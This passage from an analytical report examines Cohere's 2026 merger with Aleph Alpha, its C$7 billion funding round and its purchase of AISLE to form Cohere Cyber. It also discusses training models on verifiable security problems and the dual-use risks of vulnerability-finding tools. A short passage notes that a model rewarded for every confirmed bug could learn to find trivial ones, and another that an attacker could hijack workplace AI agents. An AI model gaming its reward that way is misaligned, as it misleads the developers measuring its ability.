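If the combined company were worth $20 billion, Aleph Alpha's owners would get a 10% stake worth about $2 billion, a very high price for a company with so little revenue in 2023. But they were getting shares, not cash, and investors had valued Cohere at just $7 billion seven months earlier. If Cohere was still worth $7 billion and Aleph Alpha added almost nothing, the stake would be worth closer to $700 million.

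The April percentages will also shrink as new investors come in. If Cohere sells ordinary shares for the full C$7 billion (Canadian dollars) it is seeking, and its target valuation of C$35.7 billion includes that money, the new investors would own about 20%, Cohere's earlier shareholders about 72% and Aleph Alpha's about 8%. The Schwarz Group's total stake could still grow, because it is also investing in the new round.

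Some observers object to the word "merger". A person familiar with the deal told BetaKit in April that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, from the investment newsletter hightechinvesting, called the deal an acquisition paid for in shares and argued that the official language suggested an equality that did not exist. The ownership figures support that view. But Aleph Alpha's side also got a second headquarters and two of the top jobs, which is more influence than 10% of the shares would normally bring.

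### What Germany and Canada were promised

Germany seems to have obtained better terms between April and September. In April the plan was to keep the headquarters in Toronto, according to heise online's *AI Collaboration*. By September, Berlin was to be a headquarters too. Gomez also promised in April that Aleph Alpha would gain staff as part of Cohere.

In its September press release, Cohere (2026) committed to investing in both countries and offered "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Such safeguards could range from a German veto over moving research abroad, which would bind the company for years, to an advisory board that it could ignore. Heise online wrote in April that those involved had promised to respect Europe's wishes on sovereignty, but that no standard rules for doing so existed yet.

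The German government planned to become an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders give a company steady income and reassure other customers. It also planned to favour sovereign AI in public purchasing, according to The Decoder.

### Has the deal closed?

The merger had probably not closed by 13 November, and no closing announcement from either company is known as of early December. On 13 November, Cohere listed Aleph Alpha among four transactions it had "completed" in 2026, but BetaKit described the merger as still in its final stages.

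The Aleph Alpha deal had probably not closed when Cohere wrote the sentence about the four transactions, though a company normally knows better than a journalist whether its own deal has closed. In that sentence, Cohere linked the name Aleph Alpha to its September post, where it announced only the signing and said the deal "remains subject to final regulatory approvals". Cohere would probably have linked to news of the closing if there had been any. In the post containing that sentence, Cohere also celebrated the completion of the AISLE purchase at length, and the far larger Aleph Alpha deal would surely have deserved as much.

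BetaKit's evidence is not strong either. Its phrase "in the final stages" links to its own September article, so the reporter may have relied on two-month-old information rather than checking again. BetaKit's figure of more than 800 Cohere employees slightly supports its account, because the total should have exceeded 1,000 if Aleph Alpha's employees had already joined.

Cohere's October press release was just as inconsistent. The copy on WebWire lists Aleph Alpha among the "acquisitions", but the version on Cohere's own site describes a "partnership". Most likely, Cohere corrected its page after WebWire had copied it. The word "completed" in November may have been a similar mistake, or Cohere may have meant that it had finished negotiating.

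By September, regulatory approval was the only obstacle Cohere mentioned. The news site Claw Times, citing BetaKit, had reported that the deal needed approval from bodies including the German government and possibly the European Union. Germany looks unlikely to refuse, since its minister responsible for digital policy helped to announce the deal and his government wants to be a customer. A delay is more plausible. BetaKit reported in September that the companies expected to close the deal before the end of the year.

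Companies whose merger is under review generally have to operate separately until it is approved. AISLE's team therefore joined Cohere before Aleph Alpha's did, even though Cohere had announced the Aleph Alpha deal almost six months earlier. Cohere Cyber may also have to wait before it can treat Aleph Alpha's German customers as its own.

### The C$7 billion funding round

Cohere is paying for its growth with a Series E, usually a private company's fifth main funding round. On 29 October it announced the round's "initial close", meaning the first investors had committed their money but others could still join. Cohere aimed to raise up to C$7 billion, or about US$5.2 billion at the exchange rate BetaKit used in September. It called the round the largest private capital raise in Canadian history.

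Telecompaper prematurely reported in its headline that Cohere had raised the full amount (*Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*). Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, noted that Cohere had not disclosed how much it had secured at the initial close, and that the valuation was only prospective. Two weeks later BetaKit reported that Cohere had secured most of the C$7 billion.

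Investors' interest grew quickly, judging by the target alone. In early September, The Globe and Mail had reported that Cohere was close to raising between US$2 billion and US$3 billion. Before this round, the company had raised about US$1.6 billion in total.

The valuation has risen even faster:

| Date | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | US$5.5 billion | Cohere alone |
| August 2025 | US$6.8 billion | Cohere alone |
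| September 2025 | US$7 billion | Cohere alone |
| April 2026 | About US$20 billion | Combined with Aleph Alpha, as newspapers reported |
| October 2026 | C$35.7 billion (about US$26 billion) | Prospective value in the Series E |

The valuations in the last two rows may be closer than they look. If the October figure includes the C$7 billion of new money, the company is worth C$28.7 billion, or about US$21 billion, without it. Investors would then have raised their estimate only slightly since April, and most of the increase would be the new money.

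Cohere's latest known revenue figure is more than US$240 million in "annual recurring revenue", which BetaKit reported in or before April. Companies usually calculate this by projecting customers' current subscription and contract payments over a full year, so it is not the same as a year's actual sales. A valuation of US$26 billion is about 110 times that figure. Cohere has probably grown since that report, but even if revenue had doubled by October, the multiple would be about 55. Investors are paying for what they expect Cohere to become, and much of that depends on the Aleph Alpha deal and on governments keeping their promises to buy.

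### The Canadian government as an investor

The Canadian government is a new investor in the round. BetaKit put the government's contribution at up to $1.6 billion, almost certainly in Canadian dollars, which would be about US$1.2 billion.

At the full amount, Canada would provide almost a quarter of the C$7 billion. The Schwarz Group, the lead investor, committed €500 million in April, which BetaKit converted to C$800 million. Unless Schwarz has added to that sum, Canadian taxpayers could put in twice as much. The two contributions may not be comparable, however, because Schwarz described its own as "structured financing", a broad term for arrangements that can mix loans and shares or release money in stages.

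If all of Canada's money bought ordinary shares at the target valuation, the government would own about 4.5% of Cohere. That is too little to control the company, but a government can have influence in other ways, such as through conditions on the money or its power to approve a later sale.

The other new investors include Bell Ventures, part of the Canadian telecoms group BCE, and the investment firm Bullhound Capital. The returning investors include Inovia Capital, Prosperity7 Ventures and the American chipmaker Nvidia. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) lists Nvidia as a backer alongside Canada and Schwarz. The company sells independence from American AI, but Nvidia, one of its owners, is an American supplier that makes most of the chips on which developers train large models.

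It isn't known whether Cohere used money from this round to buy AISLE. The timing would allow it, since the initial close came two weeks after the letter of intent and before either company announced that the purchase was complete. But Cohere could also have paid with older funds or its own shares.

### Reliant AI

Cohere made a smaller purchase in May 2026, buying Reliant AI, a company based in Montréal and Berlin that makes AI for drug research. Cohere planned to build Reliant's technology into North for Pharma, a version of its workplace platform for people who develop medicines, run clinical trials and analyse scientific data. It also took over Reliant's relationships with customers, including the drugmakers GSK, Kyowa Kirin and Medicus Pharma, according to Baker McKenzie. Cohere already had similar products for banks and telecoms companies. As with AISLE, the purchase gave Cohere a specialist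 team, a product for customers who have to be careful with their data, and more staff in Europe.

### The case for a company outside the US and China

Many governments and companies don't want to depend on AI from the United States or China. They want control over their data and protection against losing access, since an American provider has to obey American export rules. Fortune (2026) described Cohere and Aleph Alpha as part of a movement among "middle powers", including France, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, to build AI under their own control.

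BetaKit considered Cohere and France's Mistral the only leading AI developers based outside the United States and China, which makes them attractive to such customers. Scheer called the planned company "a real counterweight" for organisations that refuse to leave control of their AI to a single provider or country.

The second argument is about size. Training models requires expensive chips and scarce researchers, and the companies said in April that they could develop new models much faster by pooling both. Aleph Alpha also has relationships with German public bodies that a Canadian company would need years to build. Cohere has a much larger business and a current line of models, Command, which customers can run on their own machines.

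To show how large the market could be, the companies cited a McKinsey estimate that spending on AI services would exceed $1 trillion a year, with nearly $600 billion of it related to sovereignty. The estimate is little guide to Cohere's future sales, because a company that provides models and workplace software can compete for only some of that spending. Cohere's recurring revenue of $240 million would be about 0.04% of the $600 billion.

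### Can it keep up?

Asked on stage in Montréal whether the combined company could truly rival OpenAI and Anthropic, Weinbach answered yes: "That's why we're joining forces."

Aleph Alpha's history is a reason for doubt. It competed to build large models with strong German backers, but stopped within five years of its founding, which The Decoder described as a choice to stop burning money. Cohere now wants to use its new funding for frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, so Aleph Alpha's researchers would be returning to work their company gave up. They would have far more money this time, but their rivals have also advanced.

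Cohere is more comparable to Mistral than to the American giants. In September, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, which BetaKit converted to C$4.8 billion and C$33.7 billion. If Cohere reaches its full target, it will have raised almost 50% more than Mistral at a similar valuation. That would be a respectable position among developers outside the United States and China, though these figures don't measure the quality of either company's models.

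Cohere may not need the best model. Organisations that insist on running AI on their own machines, such as AISLE's customers on isolated networks, mostly can't install the leading commercial models. To win these customers, Cohere has to beat Mistral and the free downloadable models, including Chinese ones if the customer will accept them. That is easier than matching OpenAI, though free competitors will limit what Cohere can charge. Customers willing to use an ordinary cloud service have less reason to accept a weaker model for the sake of sovereignty.

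### How much control would Germany have?

Heise online observed that the Canadians would clearly be in charge. A German ministry may prefer a Canadian supplier to an American one, but a Canadian supplier is still foreign. Wildberger joked that the company had "German-Canadian citizenship", but its shares are not split evenly between the two sides. A future owner could also change the company's priorities unless the promised safeguards prevent it.

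The German government is also considering other suppliers. According to Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), the government planned with France, Mistral and SAP to sign a binding agreement by mid-2026 on AI for public administration and to introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030. SAP was one of Aleph Alpha's investors in 2023.

Having two suppliers makes sense for Germany, because a government that wants to avoid dependence gains little by moving all its work from one company to another. A policy of favouring sovereign AI could therefore bring orders to Mistral as easily as to Cohere. Mistral can also present itself as an EU company, which Cohere can't fully match even with a headquarters in Berlin.

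## What does Cohere want AISLE for?

Cohere has given three reasons for the purchase. It wants a security product to sell to governments and regulated companies, better protection for its own software, and hard problems on which to test and train its models. The commercial reason is the easiest to check because AISLE was already selling the product, while the other two are based mostly on plans.

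### Cohere Cyber since the sale

Vlček leads Cohere Cyber and is the only one of the three founders with a post there, although a heading in Cohere's October release placed all three "within newly-formed Cohere Cyber". Fort leads AI security research and joins core model training, and Baloo is chief information security officer. Brejlová reported in November that Baloo would also be CIO.

CIO usually stands for chief information officer, who runs a company's internal computer systems, though Brejlová translated it as technology director. If Baloo does hold both posts, one person can order a fix and see it through. But that person would also be checking the systems they run, which is why some companies separate the two jobs.

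Few of the plans had visible results by early December:

| Plan | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A global cybersecurity business | AISLE's customers have dealt with Cohere Cyber since 10 November |
| Stronger security products | AISLE's existing products, under their old names |
| A global centre in Prague | AISLE's existing office, with no sum or hiring target for the expansion |
| Security research that feeds into model training | Fort's appointment |

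The newest product on AISLE's website in mid-November was an MCP server, a connector that lets AI coding assistants use AISLE's tools while a developer works. Cohere can take little credit for it, because AISLE announced it on 9 November, one day before the sale, and had already listed it among its October releases.

At the start of December, the latest item in AISLE's newsroom was still the curl audit of 14 October. After the sale, the product menu on Cohere's website listed its workplace platform, a search tool and several kinds of model, but no security product. Only a few weeks had passed, and newly bought companies often go quiet while they reorganise. Cohere didn't present its plans as finished in its November post, where it wrote that the founders "will become" executives and that it "plans" to invest in Prague.

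### Security tools for closed networks

Gomez argues that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign companies. In June he told Fortune (2026) that renting was "a national security risk". He thinks countries need to control the data centres, chips and models.

The case for running AI on a customer's own machines is stronger for a tool that finds vulnerabilities than for most other AI products. The tool has to read a company's source code, and it produces a list of the places where the company is easiest to attack. A bank that refuses to send customer records to an outside provider has at least as much reason to keep that list to itself.

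Cohere already markets its products to banks, healthcare companies, public bodies, telecoms companies, energy suppliers and manufacturers, so Cohere Cyber can approach organisations that know Cohere. According to The Next Web, AISLE built Snapshot, its one-off audit, for similar buyers, including defence contractors.

There is some evidence of demand. Vlček's talks with Cohere began during work with a customer, so at least one organisation was interested in both companies' work. ENISA's code review was the same kind of job.

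None of AISLE's other named customers is a bank, a hospital or a defence contractor, so they fit the sales pitch less well. Such organisations often don't let suppliers name them, so their absence is weak evidence that AISLE doesn't serve them. The number of customers who run AISLE's products on their own machines would be far more informative, but neither company has published it.

AISLE (2026) promised in June that Snapshot would run in an air-gapped network with "no compromise on capability". That is hard to believe, because an isolated customer can install few of the strongest models. The flat fee, which doesn't depend on how much the models are used, should at least appeal to public bodies with fixed budgets.

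Cohere may be able to help with the shortage of models. It develops models that customers can run themselves, so it could train one specifically for AISLE's work. Until the sale, AISLE had to adapt whatever downloadable models other developers released. The benefit depends on whether Cohere's models prove better at security work than those AISLE was adapting, and there is no public comparison.

### Securing Cohere's own software

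Cohere has good reason to worry about flaws in its own products. Customers give the AI agents in North, its workplace platform, access to documents and internal systems, so an attacker who took control of an agent might reach them too. If Cohere's engineers miss a flaw before release, it could stay on a ministry's isolated network for months after they have written the fix.

AISLE has some experience with AI products. In July, Fort wrote on AISLE's blog about a vulnerability its system had found in three code editors, including Cursor and Google's Antigravity, which are built around AI assistants. The flaw could let an attacker run code on a developer's computer after a single click.

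Cohere bought cubic partly for the same purpose. cubic's software uses AI to review code, which developers traditionally do for each other before accepting a change. BetaKit reported that cubic's team would help Cohere's engineers spot vulnerabilities, improve their code and work faster. Cohere didn't disclose the price of this deal either.

The team will also set up a "secure coding vertical" inside Cohere. A vertical is usually a line of products for one kind of customer, so Cohere may intend to sell cubic's technology as well as use it. However, Cohere announced the "completion" of the AISLE purchase but wrote of "welcoming the team behind cubic", which weakly suggests that it values the engineers more than the existing product.

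cubic and AISLE overlap, because AISLE's platform also examines each new change to a customer's code. Their emphasis is different, though. A code reviewer looks for any mistake or clumsy design, while AISLE searches for mistakes that an attacker could use. One tool that did both would be convenient for developers, who could deal with all the comments on a change at once.

Cohere could have protected its own code by paying for AISLE's platform like any other customer, but buying the company also gives it AISLE's people. Baloo has run security at several large companies, and AISLE's engineers can now examine Cohere's unreleased software as colleagues.

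Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Cohere's security improves. One useful sign would be CVE records for flaws in North, because a company that searches its own products seriously should find some. When AISLE gained the right to issue identifiers for flaws in its own products, Baloo said in the announcement (AISLE, 2026) that disclosure starts with "holding your own products to the same standard you expect of everyone else", which Baloo is now in a position to do at Cohere.

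### Security problems as training material

Developers of language models need tasks with answers they can check. Two judges may disagree about an essay a model writes, but a claim about a software flaw is easier to test. Developers can check whether the program misbehaves as the model predicted and whether a proposed repair removes the problem.

Cohere could use a fixed set of such tasks to compare each new version of a model with earlier ones. It could also use the tasks in training, by letting a model attempt each one many times and reinforcing the attempts that pass the check. Developers already train models on mathematics and programming this way, for the same reason.

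AISLE can supply new problems, which are valuable because old ones become less useful. Once a flaw and its fix are public, a later model may have been trained on them and can reproduce the answer instead of working it out. AISLE's system keeps finding flaws that no model has been trained on. If Cohere tested its models on these flaws before they were published, it would get a more accurate measure of their ability.

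But software can check only part of the answer. A program can confirm that another program crashed, but deciding whether the crash is a vulnerability often takes a person who knows the code. When Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported vulnerabilities in curl, the maintainers classed most of them as ordinary bugs. A model rewarded for every confirmed bug could become very good at finding trivial ones. Maintainers' verdicts would correct for this, but AISLE has only hundreds of accepted vulnerabilities, far fewer than the number of problems developers usually want for training.

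AISLE's promise never to train models on customers' data also limits Cohere. It rules out training on flaws in private business software, which would probably teach a model the most about what Cohere Cyber's customers need. Cohere could ask customers for permission, but those who chose AISLE for its strictness about data seem the least likely to agree.

Cohere described the plan cautiously in October, saying it saw an opportunity to explore how "difficult, verifiable security problems can help evaluate and improve future models". Brejlová likewise wrote only that the results may serve for training. The idea is sound, and Fort's new job suggests that Cohere takes it seriously. But no published test score or model shows a benefit yet, and training a new model can take many months.

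### Will customers keep their choice of model?

Before the sale, AISLE could recommend whichever model did a job best, because it had none of its own to sell. It called Snapshot "model-agnostic" and offered to connect it to whatever AI platform a customer already used. In private clouds, AISLE's software works with Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and Google's Vertex, which offer models from several developers, including some of Cohere's competitors.

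AISLE's website still advertised the choice after the sale, but neither company is known to have publicly promised to keep it for any set period. A customer who needs it to last would be safer with a guarantee in the contract.

Cohere has a good commercial reason not to restrict AISLE's system to one developer's models. The system gives different tasks to different models, so the restriction would probably make it worse or more expensive. But whenever the system uses one of Cohere's own models, Cohere avoids paying a competitor and can learn where its model fails.

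Cohere is most likely to change which models AISLE uses by default. It could make its own models the default on isolated networks, where the alternatives are weakest, and leave the others available in the cloud. Customers could still formally choose a model, but AISLE's advice about which one to use would be less neutral.

The purchase also creates a risk for AISLE's cloud service, which relies on leading commercial models. The developers of those models now have a reason to see AISLE as a competitor's product, and they could raise prices or withhold their best security models. Anthropic already limits Mythos to approved users. No developer is known to have cut off AISLE, and any that did would lose a customer.

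The companies have also changed how they describe the model's role. AISLE's slogan was "System over Model", but Cohere wrote in October that a model and the system around it "can reinforce each other". These claims can both be true, but the newer one suits Cohere better because it makes its money from models.

### Could the tools help attackers?

A tool that finds vulnerabilities can help attackers as well as defenders. Cohere said in October that more capable AI was changing both threats and defences, and argued that defences "must advance just as quickly". That is a reason to build such tools, but it leaves open who should be allowed to use them.

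The way AISLE sells Snapshot provides some protection. Its staff take part in each audit, so they know who the customer is, and the customer doesn't keep the tool. The enterprise platform, however, stays with the customer. If it ran on an air-gapped network, AISLE would have no direct way to see whose code the customer was scanning. AISLE is not known to have published criteria for turning buyers away.

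Under AISLE's published disclosure policy of June 2026, its staff contact the software's maker within a week of finding a flaw and expect a reply a week later. They may publish the flaw before the usual deadline, even against the maker's wishes, if attackers are already using it or a fix is out.

These rules apply to flaws that AISLE itself discovers in other people's software, not to flaws that customers find with AISLE's products. If a defence ministry scanned its own systems and found an unknown flaw in a widely used software library, the policy wouldn't oblige it to tell the maintainers. Some governments keep such flaws secret so that their spies can use them. This matters more for Cohere than for most owners, because governments are among the customers it most wants.

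Cohere could reduce the problem by writing a duty to report into its contracts. Some governments might refuse to sign, and Cohere would have to trust those with isolated networks to comply. Existing contracts may already contain such a clause, but their terms aren't public.

The policy also excludes flaws that AISLE exploits in "authorized red-team or offensive security engagements". This phrase normally refers to simulated attacks that a client orders on its own systems, each under a separate agreement. The exclusion is probably innocent, but a client's systems also contain other companies' software, and those companies would want to know about any flaws AISLE found in it.

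Rival developers have their own rules for handling vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software only where Anthropic has permission to do security research. OpenAI restricts who inside the company may see a vulnerability report, and its staff check whether OpenAI uses the affected software. OpenAI may also inform government agencies without the consent of the software's maker.

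Cohere now needs a similar rule about its own staff. AISLE's researchers know about flaws that have no fix yet, possibly in programs that Cohere or its competitors run. AISLE wrote its policy as an independent company, so the policy doesn't cover what the researchers may tell the rest of Cohere. The policy makes AISLE's chief information security officer responsible for updating it. Baloo held that job, now has the same title at Cohere, and would be the natural person to revise the policy.

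If Cohere uses Fort's work to train its general models to find flaws better, misuse could become harder to control. Everyone who installs those models would get some of that ability, and Cohere can't watch what they do with it. Attackers can already download capable free models from other developers, so the added danger may be small, but it would grow if Cohere's models became clearly better at finding flaws than those.

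### Competing tools, some of them free

Cohere Cyber has to compete with Google as well as with Anthropic's OSS Scanner and OpenAI's Codex Security. Google's AI agent Big Sleep searches for vulnerabilities, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service has tested open-source programs for free since 2016. AISLE has found more flaws in curl than any of these companies, but each can spend far more on computing than Cohere can.

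Free scans of open-source code could reduce AISLE's publicity. The company became known by finding flaws in OpenSSL and curl, and there will be fewer left to find if several well-funded companies search the same programs every week. The scans don't directly take away AISLE's paying customers, who mostly want their private code examined, but those customers may feel less need for a paid tool once the open-source parts of their software have fewer flaws.

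Open tools could be a more direct threat to Cohere Cyber. Nvidia, one of Cohere's investors, has formed a group with other companies to build and share such tools, as its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes. It presented the group as an alternative to defences that "sit inside a few opaque systems". Without paying AISLE, a bank could run a good open tool inside its own network and inspect how it works, which is most of what Cohere means by sovereignty.

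AISLE still has some advantages. Sorting findings and writing fixes take so much staff time that a company may prefer to pay a supplier to do both. Many regulated companies also want a supplier who will provide support and accept responsibility when something breaks. And AISLE can use open models and tools in its own system, so some of its competitors' work will improve its product.

Cohere Cyber probably faces the most competition in private clouds, where a company that already rents Anthropic's or OpenAI's models can try their security tools with little extra effort. It has fewer rivals on air-gapped networks, but these networks are less common.

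### What does Europe gain?

Cohere said the purchase would "strengthen European AI and cybersecurity capabilities". The purchase would add about 50 employees, probably not all of them in Prague.

Prague is a reasonable place to expand. Avast grew there, so the city has many engineers with security experience, and Vlček said when the deal closed that Cohere was finding a strong concentration of technical talent there. Another headline for the interview by Mareš translates as "We want to make Prague a top centre for AI". But even if Cohere doubled AISLE's staff and put every new employee in Prague, it would add only about 50 jobs, too few to make much difference to Europe's security.

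AISLE has a lot of influence for its size, because a fix in OpenSSL or curl protects users everywhere. It also reviewed the code of the website where manufacturers report exploited flaws to EU authorities. AISLE issues CVE identifiers under ENISA's supervision, though this role is modest. CyberScoop described its original authorisation as narrower than that of NATO's cybersecurity centre, which joined at the same time, but AISLE's powers have since grown.

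All of this existed before Cohere bought AISLE, so the sale itself gave Europe no new capability and passed control of an existing one to a Canadian owner. Europe could still be better off if Cohere pays for engineers AISLE couldn't have afforded, or if the alternative was a sale to an American company that would have moved the work elsewhere. It could also lose some of that capability if AISLE's best researchers spend their time on Cohere's models instead of on software that Europeans depend on. Fort has already taken a job that combines both kinds of work.

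AISLE appears to be only part of what Cohere wants in Europe. Cohere listed the purchase with Reliant AI and Aleph Alpha as part of its investment there, and BetaKit expects it to buy more European companies. For European cybersecurity, a better sign would be whether ENISA, which chose AISLE before the sale, keeps using it to check the reporting website under a Canadian owner.
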